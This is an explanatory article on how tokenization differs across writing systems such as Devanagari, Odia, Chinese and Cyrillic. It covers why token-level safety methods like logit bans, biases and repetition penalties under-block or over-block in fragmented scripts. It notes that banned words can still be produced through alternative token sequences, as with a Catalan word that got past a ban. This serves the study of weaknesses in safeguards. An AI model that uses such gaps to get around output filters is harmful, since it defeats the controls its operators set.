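# Token-level safety methods and uneven tokenization across writing systems

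## How text becomes tokens, and why writing systems fragment differently

A large language model is a program that continues text, which it processes as tokens rather than letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, converts text into a sequence of tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and converts the model's output tokens back into text. A token can hold a word, part of a word, a single character, or only some of the bytes a computer uses to store a character. Many methods that developers use to keep a model from producing harmful text act on one token at a time. They ban particular tokens, make some tokens more likely than others, mark the text statistically so that a detector can recognise it later, or score each token for danger as it appears.

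The effect of a token-level safety method depends on how much text each token holds. In English, a token is often a whole word. In Hindi or Odia, under some tokenizers, it is a third of one character, so a rule that covers a word in English covers only an unreadable piece of a character in those languages. This unevenness only roughly follows scripts (writing systems, such as Latin, Devanagari or Hangul), because one script can serve many languages and tokenizers differ greatly. It has three sources: how characters are stored as bytes, how the vocabulary is trained on a sample of text, and how a rule cuts text into chunks before that training starts.

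### From characters to bytes

Unicode, the international standard for digital text, assigns every character a number, its code point. UTF-8, the usual way of storing those numbers, uses one to four bytes for each. Basic Latin letters take one byte. Greek, Cyrillic, Hebrew and Arabic letters take two, and Devanagari, Thai, Ethiopic, Hangul and most Chinese characters take three. For example, the Devanagari letter न (na) has the code point U+0928, which UTF-8 stores as the bytes E0 A4 A8 in hexadecimal. Spaces and ordinary punctuation take one byte in every script, so running text averages slightly fewer bytes per character. Land and Arnett (2025), in *BPE Stays on SCRIPT*, counted 1.01 bytes per character in English, 1.81 in Russian, 2.33 in Korean, 2.51 in Hindi and 2.68 in Thai.

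Characters also differ in how much of a word they represent. In Devanagari, most vowels appear as signs attached to a consonant, and each sign has its own Unicode code point. A Korean Hangul syllable block combines two or more letters but normally has one code point. The word "Nepali" therefore has six characters and six bytes in English, six characters and eighteen bytes in Hindi (नेपाली), and three characters and nine bytes in Korean (네팔어).

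### Building a vocabulary merge by merge

Most current tokenizers build their vocabulary with byte-pair encoding (BPE). The byte-level version starts with a vocabulary of the 256 possible bytes. The training program counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, adds that token to the vocabulary and counts again. Many standard implementations also save the merges as an ordered list, as *Train It and Forget It* (2025) explains. To tokenize new text, the program breaks it into bytes and applies the merges in that order.

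Suppose the sample contains only the English word *and*, repeated 900 times, and its Hindi equivalent, और (aur), repeated 100 times. UTF-8 stores the two Hindi characters as E0 A4 94 and E0 A4 B0. If two pairs are equally frequent, a fixed rule breaks the tie.

| Merge | Pair | Count | Tokens in *and* | Tokens in और |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | a + n | 900 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | an + d | 900 | 1 | 6 |
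| 3 | E0 + A4 | 200 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | E0 A4 + 94 | 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | E0 A4 + B0 | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | और, both characters | 100 | 1 | 1 |

If the vocabulary has room for only three merges, *and* is one token and और is four, none of which is readable alone. E0 A4 is a byte-fragment token that can begin any of 64 code points in the Devanagari block, and the next byte determines which one. The procedure chooses merges only by frequency in the sample, not by language, and English is by far the most frequent language in most samples.

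Real merge lists also reflect their tokenizers' training data. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses them to estimate what that data was. The first fifty merges of the commercial tokenizers it examines include runs of spaces from program code and, for many languages, parts of single characters.

Vocabularies have grown. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 50,257 tokens, and GPT-4 has about 100,000. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) reports 200,019 for GPT-4o and 248,044 for the recent Chinese model Qwen 3.6. But in a vocabulary of any fixed size, giving more tokens to some languages leaves fewer for others. In *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) tripled the training text for the 44 languages on which their tokenizer still needed more tokens than GPT-4o's, while keeping the vocabulary the same size. The new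 version fell below GPT-4o's token count on 33 languages but lost its earlier advantage on eight others, including Greek and Korean.

Vocabulary size alone does little to predict how a tokenizer will split text in a given language. Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, ran the Ukrainian word for "responsibility" through six tokenizers and got four to nine tokens. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3 both have vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens, yet Llama's tokenizer splits the word into four tokens and DeepSeek's into eight. Ovcharov attributes the difference to the number of Cyrillic merges in each vocabulary.

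*Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods related to BPE. WordPiece also merges pairs but chooses them by a likelihood score, while Unigram starts from a large set of candidate pieces and prunes it. Both also depend on frequencies in the training sample, so neither removes the imbalance.

For each string, the tokenizer normally produces a single token sequence, called the canonical tokenization, but other sequences can spell the same string. With all six merges of the toy vocabulary in place, the canonical tokenization of *and* is one token, but *an* followed by *d* also spells the word, as do the three separate letters. The tokenizer will not produce those sequences from the word, but a model that chooses its output token by token can, so the distinction matters for anything that acts on tokens.

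### The cut that comes before the merges

Before BPE runs, a pre-tokenization rule cuts the text into chunks, roughly words, and no merge may cross a cut. GPT-2's rule defined a word as an unbroken run of letters, but Unicode classes Devanagari vowel signs as marks rather than letters, so the rule cuts Hindi and Nepali words at every vowel sign. In *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) show that it cuts the word above, नेपाली, into six single characters. Since no merge can rejoin them, the word needs at least six tokens, whatever the size of the vocabulary and however much Nepali is in the sample.

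A string always has at least as many tokens as chunks. For Nepali, the letters-only rule sets a minimum of 4.67 tokens per word, compared with 1.14 for a rule that keeps marks with their letters. Regmi and colleagues trained pairs of tokenizers that differed only in this rule, and measured 4.78 tokens per word with the letters-only rule and 1.58 with the repaired one. When they raised the Nepali share of the training text from 5% to 95%, the token count changed by 1.7% under the letters-only rule and by 33.9% under the repaired rule. This is strong evidence that a fault in the code can look like a shortage of data, and it means that the frequency account of BPE is correct but incomplete.

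With this fault, Thai text breaks into nine times as many chunks as it should, Malayalam into nearly six times as many, and Hindi into about three times as many. Latin, Cyrillic, Hangul and Chinese text is unaffected. GPT-4o's tokenizer has the repaired rule, but Regmi and colleagues found the letters-only version in 63.3% of the popular text-generation models they could classify on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. This figure counts models that have the fault, whether or not it harms them, and a model that handles only English is unharmed.

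Land and Arnett trained tokenizers on the same multilingual sample with GPT-4's older splitting rule and with GPT-4o's newer one. The last two columns below estimate how much the rule matters for a single word. Each value is the word's length multiplied by the average rate they measured for its language. These are expected values, not the actual splits of these words in either commercial tokenizer.

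| "Nepali" in | Characters | UTF-8 bytes | Expected tokens, GPT-4's rule | Expected tokens, GPT-4o's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (*Nepali*) | 6 | 6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Hindi (नेपाली) | 6 | 18 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Korean (네팔어) | 3 | 9 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The gap is wider in deployed tokenizers because their training samples were less balanced. Regmi and colleagues counted 10.97 tokens per word in Nepali text with GPT-2's tokenizer, 6.98 with GPT-4's and 2.32 with GPT-4o's. English text had between 1.23 and 1.28 tokens per word with all three.

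OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) shows how different tokenizers split an English word and a Japanese phrase, down to the bytes. The 28-letter English word *antidisestablishmentarianism* is five tokens in the GPT-3 tokenizer and six in GPT-4o's, all of them readable. The Japanese for "happy birthday", お誕生日おめでとう, has nine characters and 27 bytes. It is fourteen tokens in the GPT-3 tokenizer, ten of which are fragments of characters, and eight tokens in GPT-4o's. Six of those eight hold one or two whole characters, and the other two each hold part of 誕. Even a recent tokenizer that encodes Japanese more compactly still splits a character in an everyday greeting.

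### Byte fallback and the failure it hides

Earlier tokenizers replaced any character missing from the vocabulary with a special unknown token, and the share of unknown tokens became the usual check on whether a tokenizer could handle a language. Byte fallback removes the need for this token by breaking the missing character into its bytes, each of which has a vocabulary entry. Byte-level BPE doesn't need it either, because all its merges build on bytes. Neither method loses information, but both make the unknown rate zero for every language by construction, so the rate can no longer show whether a tokenizer handles a language poorly.

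In *Efficiency Measured in English*, Pramod (2026) measured how the tokenizer of TinyLlama, a small open model that uses the 32,000-token vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2, splits eleven scripts. The sample was 400 sentences per script from a machine-translated corpus. The vocabulary contains no Odia characters, so 93.6% of the tokens for Odia text were raw bytes, and the rest were spaces, digits and punctuation. An Odia word took 18.02 tokens on average, close to the theoretical maximum of 18.1 if every byte were a separate token, while a word in Latin script took 1.34. The unknown-token rate was 0.0% for every script, so it did not reveal this fragmentation.

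The Telugu, Gujarati, Kannada and Gurmukhi scripts also came close to their ceilings. The number of speakers did not predict which scripts came close. Telugu has more speakers than Malayalam, yet the vocabulary included 1% of Telugu's code points and 28% of Malayalam's.

Pramod's comparison with two other models shows why token count alone can also mislead. Multilingual BERT, an older Google model, used 1.10 tokens per Odia word, fewer than it used for Latin script. But 87.9% of those tokens were the unknown marker, roughly one for each word, which discards the text it replaces. MuRIL, whose vocabulary was made for Indian languages, used 1.59 tokens per Odia word, with no unknown tokens or raw bytes.

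TinyLlama has an old, small vocabulary and its figures are extreme, but the measurement problem is general. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) provides measures that address it. UTF-8 completeness is the share of tokens that decode to complete characters, and the character split rate is the share of multi-byte characters whose bytes fall into more than one token. For a method that has to recognise the text in a token, these two measures are more informative than sequence length.

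### Measuring fragmentation across languages

The standard measure is fertility, the average number of tokens per word:

F = number of tokens ÷ number of words

Fertility is the number of tokens per word, which is hard to count in Thai, Khmer, Burmese, Tibetan, Chinese and Japanese because they do not put spaces between words. Regmi and colleagues leave fertility undefined for these languages and report tokens per 100 characters. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026), which compares seven tokenizers on 100 languages, counts tokens per character for most of these languages. Gubler therefore warns against comparing a value of 0.67 for Chinese, which is per character, with one of 1.3 for English, which is per word. Comparisons of tokenizers within one language are sound, and they show large gains. GPT-2's tokenizer covers 1.7 bytes of Hindi per token, little more than half a Devanagari character, while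 that of Google's Gemma 3 covers 9.3 bytes, about three characters. Gemma 3 uses 0.37 tokens per Thai character and the Chinese model Kimi K2 uses 0.67 per Chinese character, so the average token in each is longer than a character.

To compare languages, researchers tokenize translations of the same sentences and divide each language's token count by the English count. This method made the subject widely known in 2023, when *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, by Petrov and colleagues, reported that the same content could take up to fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another. The paper also noted that the allocation of tokens could be arbitrary. GPT-2's vocabulary had a dedicated token for the Japanese spelling of "Zeus", while 言, the common character for "to say", took three tokens. In the same year, Ahia and colleagues linked these differences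 to prices, since commercial providers charge by the token.

*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) provides the best current figures for India, from tests of nine public tokenizers on 2,009 parallel sentences. The table gives token counts relative to English for three of the tokenizers. GPT-5 uses the same tokenizer as GPT-4o, and Sarvam is an Indian company that builds models for Indian languages.

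| Language (script) | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi (Devanagari) | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Bengali (Bengali) | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Malayalam (Malayalam) | 8.94 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| Odia (Odia) | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali (Ol Chiki) | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |
| Mizo (Latin) | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.78 |

Most of the old token penalty has gone for Hindi, Bengali and Malayalam. Odia improved much less, and Santali is slightly worse off under GPT-4o's tokenizer than under GPT-4's, even though GPT-4o's vocabulary is twice as large. Mizo is written in Latin letters but needs almost twice as many tokens as English under all three tokenizers, so the Latin alphabet does not guarantee a low token count. A newer model does not necessarily need fewer tokens either. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which DeepSeek currently offers, has the same text vocabulary and merges as the earlier V3, and still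 needs 2.81 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English.

The choice of tokenizer matters a great deal for Amharic, written in the Ethiopic script, but hardly at all for N'Ko, a West African script. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, found that Amharic has 7.36 times the fertility (tokens per word) of English under GPT-5's tokenizer and 2.47 times under Gemma 4's. For N'Ko, the ratio was close to nine under all four tokenizers in the cost comparison. N'Ko letters take two bytes each, fewer than Devanagari letters, so byte count explains little once a vocabulary has learned one script and not another. Somide's ratios tend to overstate the extra tokens needed for the same meaning, because Amharic or Zulu often puts into one word what English spreads over several. They are also not directly comparable with the Indian figures, which are ratios of total tokens for whole sentences.

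Chinese is the clearest example of a non-Latin script that tokenizers encode compactly. Even GPT-4's older tokenizer used about 56 tokens per sentence for Chinese characters, compared with an average of 50 for languages in Latin script, 334 for Odia and 357 for Burmese (Teklehaymanot and Nejdl, 2025, *Tokenization Disparities as Infrastructure Bias*). Greek, a European language with a long presence on the web, ranges from 2.29 to 5.73 tokens per word in Ovcharov's comparison, depending on the model.

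Fragmentation depends on both the language and the tokenizer, and a general claim about "non-Latin scripts" will be wrong about several of the largest scripts. Fragmentation can also vary within one language. Many people type Hindi in Latin letters, and GPT-4's tokenizer produces only 0.40 times as many tokens for this romanized text as for the same text in Devanagari. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the two counts are nearly equal. Token counts cannot show whether a model with high fertility in a language is also less accurate or less safe in it.

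### How a model chooses the next token

A model generates text one token at a time. It converts each token of the text so far into a list of numbers, passes these through its layers, and ends with one raw score, a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. With GPT-4o's vocabulary that makes about 200,000 logits at each step. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

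Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which flattens the distribution when high and sharpens it when low. The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities (or takes the most likely one), appends it to the text, and repeats until the model produces an end marker.

In a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, at a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. A logit bias adds a fixed number to one token's logit, which changes the probabilities smoothly. A bias of −1 on the leading token lowers its probability to 42% and raises the others to 42% and 16%. A logit mask sets the leading token's logit to minus infinity, which reduces its probability to zero and raises the others to 73% and 27%. In both cases, the other tokens gain the lost probability in proportion to their original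 probabilities, whatever text they represent.

Safety methods can act at several points in this loop. A filter can check the prompt before it reaches the model. Steering changes the activations inside the layers. Biases and masks alter the logits, as do methods that add scores from a second, safer model. A watermark favours a secret, changing set of tokens by altering either the logits or the random draw. A monitor checks each token after the draw and can stop the output before the user sees more.

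The model computes the logits and performs every later step once per token. GPT-4's tokenizer produces nearly five times as many tokens for Hindi as for the same content in English, so a token-level safety method has nearly five times as many chances to act. At many of these points, the method does not yet have a complete character to judge.

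## Banning and penalising single tokens

Several companies and programs let developers change the logits of chosen tokens without access to a model's internals. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* documents one such setting, *logit_bias*. The developer lists token IDs (each token's number in the vocabulary) and gives each a value between −100 and 100, which the system adds to the token's logit before sampling. Values between −1 and 1 make a token slightly less or more likely, while values near −100 should ban it and values near 100 should force it. Not every model accepts the setting, and support varies most among the newer reasoning models.

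vLLM's *sampling_params*, part of the documentation for a widely used open-source program that runs models, has the same setting with the same range. It adds a list of allowed tokens, which removes everything not on it, and a *bad_words* setting that takes words instead of IDs. Anthropic offers no equivalent to users who reach its models through software written for OpenAI's. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, that route ignores logit biases and repetition penalties, and it does so silently, so a developer who switches models this way loses any token bans without seeing an error.

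All of these settings act on token IDs, even when the developer types a word. In OpenAI's help page example, the developer has to look up two IDs for the English word "time", because "time" with a leading space is a different token from "time" without one. The page also warns that the word can still appear with different capitals or as a sequence of other tokens, and that a bias on part of a word can affect other words containing that part. Under-blocking is when a rule misses unwanted text, and over-blocking is when it suppresses harmless text. Both are minor for a common English word. How much they grow as words split into more tokens is partly arithmetic, which the next three subsections work through with invented probabilities before the measurements are presented.

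### The effect of a bias on one token

Let p be a token's probability before the bias and z its logit, at a temperature of 1. If S is the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all the other tokens, then p = e^z ÷ (e^z + S). Adding b to the logit gives e^(z+b) ÷ (e^(z+b) + S), and dividing top and bottom by e^z + S turns this into

p′ = p·e^b ÷ (1 − p + p·e^b)

With p = 0.20 and b = −5, the new probability is about 0.17%. The formula is easier to remember in terms of odds, p ÷ (1 − p), because a bias multiplies a token's odds by e^b, whatever else is in the vocabulary. A bias of −5 therefore divides the odds by about 148. This divides an unlikely token's probability by nearly 148 too, but reduces the probability of a token the model was almost certain to choose by a much smaller factor.

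| Probability before | b = −1 | b = −5 | b = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.75% | 0.014% | below 0.001% |
| 20% | 8.4% | 0.17% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 77% | 5.7% | 0.04% |
| 99% | 97% | 40% | 0.45% |

At −100 the multiplier is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is a ban for all practical purposes. A hard ban, or logit mask, is the limit as b falls to minus infinity. For a whole set B of banned tokens, *(G)I-DLE* (2025) gives the new probability of each remaining token x as

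Q(x) = P(x) ÷ Σ P(j), with the sum over all tokens j outside B

The bottom row of the first table matters most for fragmented scripts. Once a model has written the first two bytes of a three-byte character, or the first half of a rare word, the next token is often so close to certain that a moderate bias has little effect on its probability.

### Words of several tokens

The probability that a model writes a word as a given sequence of tokens is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. If a word has three tokens with conditional probabilities of 20%, 99% and 99%, the probability of the whole word is 19.6%. The effect of a bias of −5 on that probability depends on which token the developer applies it to.

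| Tokens with a bias of −5 | Probability of the word |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| First only | 0.16% |
| Last only | 7.9% |
| All three | 0.03% |

When a word is split into three tokens, penalising the first accounts for nearly all of the reduction in the word's probability, because the first token largely determines the rest. But many other words often begin with the same token, and they all become less likely by the same proportion. Penalising all three tokens makes the target word slightly less likely still, but it also affects every other word that contains any of them. In English, those tokens may be rare. GPT-4's tokenizer, however, uses about seven tokens for an average Nepali word, and penalising all of them changes the odds of tokens that are mostly in constant use elsewhere.

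There is direct evidence from English that shared pieces carry the statistics of whole words. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) describes a fixed set of token biases trained to raise a model's accuracy. The training lowered the scores of 5,602 tokens, including fragments such as *ime*, from "time" and "prime", and *reet*, from "street". The paper attributes the fragments' low scores to the words that contained them, which tended to appear in poorer continuations, rather than to the fragments themselves. A bias on *ime* still affects both "time" and "prime".

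A ban that takes context into account can avoid blocking most other words that share tokens with the banned word. vLLM's *bad_words* setting blocks only the last token of a forbidden word, and only when the preceding tokens match, so it affects another word only if that word contains the whole banned sequence. The model may, however, be left partway through a word that it can't finish in the usual way. It must then produce a different word, a misspelling or the same string using different tokens.

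vLLM's published code encodes each forbidden word with and without a leading space, but keeps the spaced version only if it starts with a different token and has the same number of tokens as the unspaced version. If a word takes one token after a space and two at the start of a text, only the two-token version goes on the list, and the model can still produce the word's ordinary mid-sentence form.

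### A Devanagari case

The Hindi word और (aur, "and") serves here as an example of a word a developer wants to ban. With the three-merge toy vocabulary from the previous section, it becomes four tokens: E0 A4, 94, E0 A4 and B0. The table shows which text each possible ban would affect, assuming the tokenizer has to build these characters from bytes.

| Ban | Text affected |
|---|---|
| E0 A4 | All 64 code points from U+0900 to U+093F, including every ordinary Hindi consonant |
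| 94 | Any character whose last byte is 94, including औ (au) and the Cyrillic capital Д |
| B0 | Any character whose last byte is B0, including र (ra) and the Cyrillic small а |
| B0, but only after the other three tokens | और itself, and any word that contains it, such as औरत (aurat, "woman") |

The other 64 Devanagari code points, which include most vowel signs and the digits, begin with E0 A5. Practically every Hindi word starts with a character from the E0 A4 half, so banning the E0 A4 fragment bans the usual spelling of Hindi. Banning B0 would remove a very common Russian letter as well as a very common Hindi one. Only the ban in the last row resembles banning a word in English, and it still removes "woman" along with "and".

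A softer bias also works poorly. Suppose the model is about to begin a Hindi word and gives the fragment E0 A4 a probability of 90%. The word the developer wants to suppress accounts for 2 of those 90 percentage points. A bias of −5 lowers the fragment to 5.7% and the unwanted word to 0.13%, while the other words that begin with the same fragment fall from 88% to 5.6%. The remaining 94% goes to other tokens, such as punctuation, digits and Latin letters. If the unwanted word had its own token with the same initial 2%, the same bias would have cut it to 0.014%. Biasing the fragment therefore reduces the unwanted word's probability by a factor of about 16 instead of about 145, and also suppresses most other Hindi words.

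A model can still produce और under a hard ban on E0 A4, because a byte-level vocabulary also contains E0 and A4 as separate tokens, so the model can write each character as three single bytes. With all six merges of the toy vocabulary, *and* has three possible token sequences. और has ten, because each of its two characters can be tokenized in three ways, which gives nine combinations, and the whole word is also a single token. A ban on the canonical tokenization therefore leaves two alternatives for the English word and nine for the Hindi one. These counts do not measure how often a model would use each sequence. Models mostly see canonical sequences in training, so the alternatives normally have very low probabilities, but banning the canonical sequence raises the relative weight of all the others.

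OpenAI's warning about capitals, however, applies to English, Russian and Greek, where a ban can under-block by missing capitalised variants. Devanagari, Thai and Chinese have no capital letters, so a ban in those scripts has fewer variants to cover.

Whether the Devanagari case applies, and how far, depends on the tokenizer. GPT-4o's vocabulary includes common Hindi characters and many whole Hindi words, so banning one of those words raises roughly the same difficulties as in English. The case fits older, smaller vocabularies, and scripts that newer vocabularies still cover poorly. Llama 2's tokenizer, for example, splits Odia into single bytes, and the first of each character's three bytes is always E0. The same byte begins the encoding of 2,048 code points, including those for the main scripts of India, Thai, Lao and Tibetan. Banning the first token of one Odia word therefore blocks every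 one of those characters that the vocabulary lacks.

A ban is most reliable when a single token contains all the unwanted text. In a test that masked whole scripts, *CHERRY* (2026) found that such bans were exact, and the only tokens that got through were byte fragments that had been deliberately exempted.

### What word bans have done in practice

The broadest measurements of word bans across languages come from machine translation. In *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*, Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues (2023) studied translations that contain a toxic word when the source has none. Their method, MinTox, translates a sentence and checks the result against a list of toxic words for the target language. If it finds one, and finds none in the source, it translates the sentence again with the token sequences for that word and its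 differently capitalized versions banned. The ban is a standard component of Hugging Face's software library.

In translations from English, banning listed toxic words reduced the share of sentences containing one from 0.592% to 0.033% on one test set and from 0.407% to 0.030% on another, averaged over up to 164 languages. Translation quality dropped slightly, from 17.96 to 17.29 on BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a human translation. These results show that word bans can work in many languages at once when the model and its word lists were built for those languages.

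Two features of the study limit what it can show about scripts. First, the detector matches text against word lists, so toxic words missing from the lists are neither banned nor counted. Second, the researchers excluded Igbo, Burmese, Nepali and Assamese from the speech-translation tests because the detector flagged too much in them. Burmese, Nepali and Assamese use scripts with three-byte characters, where a tokenization effect would be easiest to see. In the same tests, bans removed 93% of the added toxicity in text translated into English and 83% in text translated out of it. Word lists, model quality and tokenization could all contribute to that gap, and the study was not designed to separate them.

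Costa-jussà and colleagues did observe under-blocking in Catalan, a Latin-script language. A native speaker checked the speech system's flagged Catalan output and found a real toxic word in 231 outputs before the ban and 21 after it. Eighteen of those 21 contained *porqueria* ("filth"). The unfiltered system had produced that word 17 times, and all 17 remained after the ban. Costa-jussà and colleagues explain that the software banned one segmentation, *por* + *quer* + *ia*, and the model produced the word using another. The eighteenth instance replaced a different banned word.

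The Catalan result is the best available evidence that the extra token sequences counted above matter in practice. It also shows that the cause is the number of pieces in a word, not the script itself. Words in fragmented scripts have more pieces, so they should be more exposed, but this is an inference from one word in one system.

Inflected forms of a banned word can also get through, because the method bans only the exact word it detected. In Spanish, toxic outputs fell from 826 to 59, but the remaining words include *estúpida*, the feminine form of "stupid", while the list for the unfiltered output has the masculine *estúpido*. The researchers also tried banning the entire word list at once. For speech translated out of English, this roughly halved the remaining toxicity, from 0.176% to 0.080% of sentences, but lowered BLEU by about one point, from 24.92 to 23.89. They chose to ban only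 the detected word, mainly because it was faster.

Another way to handle inflection is to ban stems. *Don't Say It!* (2026) tests language models on the party game Taboo, in which a player must describe a word without using certain related words. One of its methods reduces each forbidden word to its stem and bans every token that is a prefix of the stem or starts with it. This covers inflected and derived forms but, according to the paper, sometimes suppresses appropriate words that share a root. Another method waits until the model has completed a word, then backtracks if its stem matches that of a forbidden word.

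Prefixes are a reasonable unit in English, but even there, a literal ban on every token that is a prefix of a forbidden word would include one-letter tokens. In a script whose characters are split across byte tokens, applying the rule to bytes would ban E0 and E0 A4 for any forbidden Hindi word, which would also block many harmless words in the script. Applying it to decoded text would miss these tokens, because a byte fragment does not decode to any character, so the forbidden word could still be generated.

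### Penalties that count tokens

Presence and frequency penalties discourage a model from repeating itself. They are quality settings more than safety settings, but they use the same mechanism as a logit bias, with a value that changes as the text grows. If cᵢ is the number of times token i has appeared in the output so far, the adjusted logit is

z′ᵢ = zᵢ − α·[cᵢ > 0] − β·cᵢ

The presence penalty α applies once to any token that has already appeared, and the frequency penalty β applies once for each appearance. OpenAI and vLLM accept values between −2 and 2 for both. vLLM also has a repetition penalty, which covers tokens in the prompt as well as the output.

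Penalising repeated tokens rests on the assumption that they indicate repeated content. This is roughly true of a token such as "time", but not of a fragment that begins half the characters in a script. Suppose a Hindi passage of 100 characters contains 60 that begin with E0 A4, and the tokenizer builds them from bytes. A mild frequency penalty of 0.1 then amounts to a bias of −6 on that fragment, which would lower a probability of 90% to 2.2%. An English word that has appeared twice in a passage of the same length gets a bias of −0.2, which lowers a probability of 20% to 17%. With the repetition penalty, a long Hindi prompt can have this effect before the model has written anything.

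Common tokens cause trouble even without fragmentation. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps, fell into runaway repetition under the standard penalties, sometimes in 4% of outputs or more. The frequency penalty ignores length, so in a long text it gradually bans spaces, full stops and other tokens the model needs. In one example, a model repeated a token until the penalty grew too large, then began repeating another. The paper's replacement penalises repeated sequences within a fixed window instead of single tokens. Since GPT-4's tokenizer needs nearly five times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, the same build-up should begin after about a fifth as much text in Hindi, though the paper did not test this.

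The need for such penalties may be greatest outside English. In *The Challenge of Achieving Attributability in Multilingual Table-to-Text Generation*, Haussmann (2025) fine-tuned Google's multilingual mT5 models to describe tables in English, several African languages and others. The models repeated themselves heavily, especially in languages other than English, and one Swahili output kept repeating a two-word phrase. Haussmann added a repetition penalty to every model but gives no rates for the problem. Most of the African languages involved use the Latin script, so the observation is evidence about low-resource languages, not about fragmentation.

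The extreme case is a model in which every token is one byte. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) converted the Chinese model Qwen3.8-27B into this form. They cut its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384, of which 256 are the possible bytes, and trained it further on Chinese and English. The converted model kept most of its ability but tended to repeat itself. A repeated run of eight units appeared in 46% of its sampled answers, compared with 6% for another company's model on the same prompts. Turning on presence and frequency penalties had no effect.

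The paper attributes the failure to every common byte appearing within the first few steps, after which the penalty lowers all of them together. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so an equal shift to every token cancels out. This reasoning is nearly exact for the presence penalty. It is weaker for the frequency penalty, because common bytes accumulate larger penalties than rare ones, which should distort the text rather than have no effect. The paper gives no figures for the penalties or their strengths, and some of the evidence comes from earlier pilot models. The proposed cause is plausible, but no one has yet measured how the effect changes as tokens get shorter.

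An early safeguard from Zhang and colleagues banned any byte that would continue a recent repetition. On a pilot model it was active on 41% of decoding steps, because English, program code and mathematical notation often repeat some string of bytes within 16 bytes. On a set of difficult science questions, the rule raised the score from 48.0 to 60.6 when the model reasoned before answering, because it broke real loops, but lowered it from 60.6 to 53.0 when the model answered directly. Zhang and colleagues now leave the logits unchanged until a loop has lasted 1,024 steps, and then force the model to close that part of its output.

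vLLM has a comparable detector that ends a response when a sequence of tokens repeats. The developer sets the maximum length of the pattern in tokens, so this limit also depends on the tokenizer. A phrase of five tokens in English may take more than twenty in Hindi with GPT-4's tokenizer, and a limit that a developer chose on English text would let it repeat.

### Word lists in different languages

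A word ban covers only the words on its list, and public lists differ far more between languages than tokenizers do. In *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a public collection of toxic words in fifteen languages to mark words for a model to rewrite.

| Language | Entries |
|---|---|
| Russian | 140,517 |
| Tatar | 15,629 |
| Japanese | 328 |
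| German | 247 |
| Amharic | 245 |
| Hindi | 133 |

The Russian list is about a thousand times as long as the Hindi one. Entry counts overstate the difference in coverage if a long list spells out every inflected form of each word, which is one way to catch forms like *estúpida*. List length also doesn't track script, the amount of text online, or the number of speakers. German, which uses Latin script and has plenty of text online, has about as many entries as Amharic, and Tatar has more than a hundred times as many entries as Hindi despite having far fewer speakers. Banning every word in this collection gives Hindi speakers little protection, even if the tokenizer handles Hindi well.

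Longer lists have their own drawbacks. Each entry becomes one or more token sequences, and vLLM caps the number of sequences that a request may ban. Each entry also causes some over-blocking, as suggested by the BLEU point that MinTox lost with the full list.

### Unwanted phrases inside the vocabulary

In Chinese, unlike Odia, GPT-4o's vocabulary contains single tokens for entire phrases, many of them advertisements for gambling and pornography. For *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had six experts label every token of more than two Chinese characters in that vocabulary. The experts classed 773 of these tokens (46.6%) as polluted, including 459 related to online gambling and 219 to adult content. The rest are mostly phrases such as "watch online" and "free video", along with unofficial game services and oddities, so the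 total includes some text that is merely spam. GPT-5 and OpenAI's open-weight models use the same vocabulary.

Spam pages repeat the same phrases without variation, so BPE merges those phrases into single tokens. One gambling phrase from GPT-4o's vocabulary appears 67 times at the top and bottom of an otherwise normal news page in a public web corpus. GPT-4's older vocabulary has no polluted tokens by the same definition, so the problem is avoidable. A detector that the researchers trained found 48 polluted tokens among the long Chinese tokens in Qwen's vocabulary (1.00%) and 17 in DeepSeek-V3's (0.17%). *SuperBPE* (2025), which proposes tokens that span several words, also notes sentence-long pornographic tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary. It limits its tokens to four words, with no measurable loss of efficiency or model quality.

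A polluted token is an unusually easy target for a token ban, because banning one ID removes the usual form of an entire phrase and affects nothing else. However, the model can still spell the phrase with separate tokens for its characters, which often have ordinary uses. The Chinese term for a pornographic film, for example, combines 毛 ("wool") with 片 ("film"). Banning those two characters would block the term, but it would also prevent the model from writing "wool" and "film". Over-blocking can therefore occur with whole characters as well as byte fragments, even in a script that tokenizers encode compactly.

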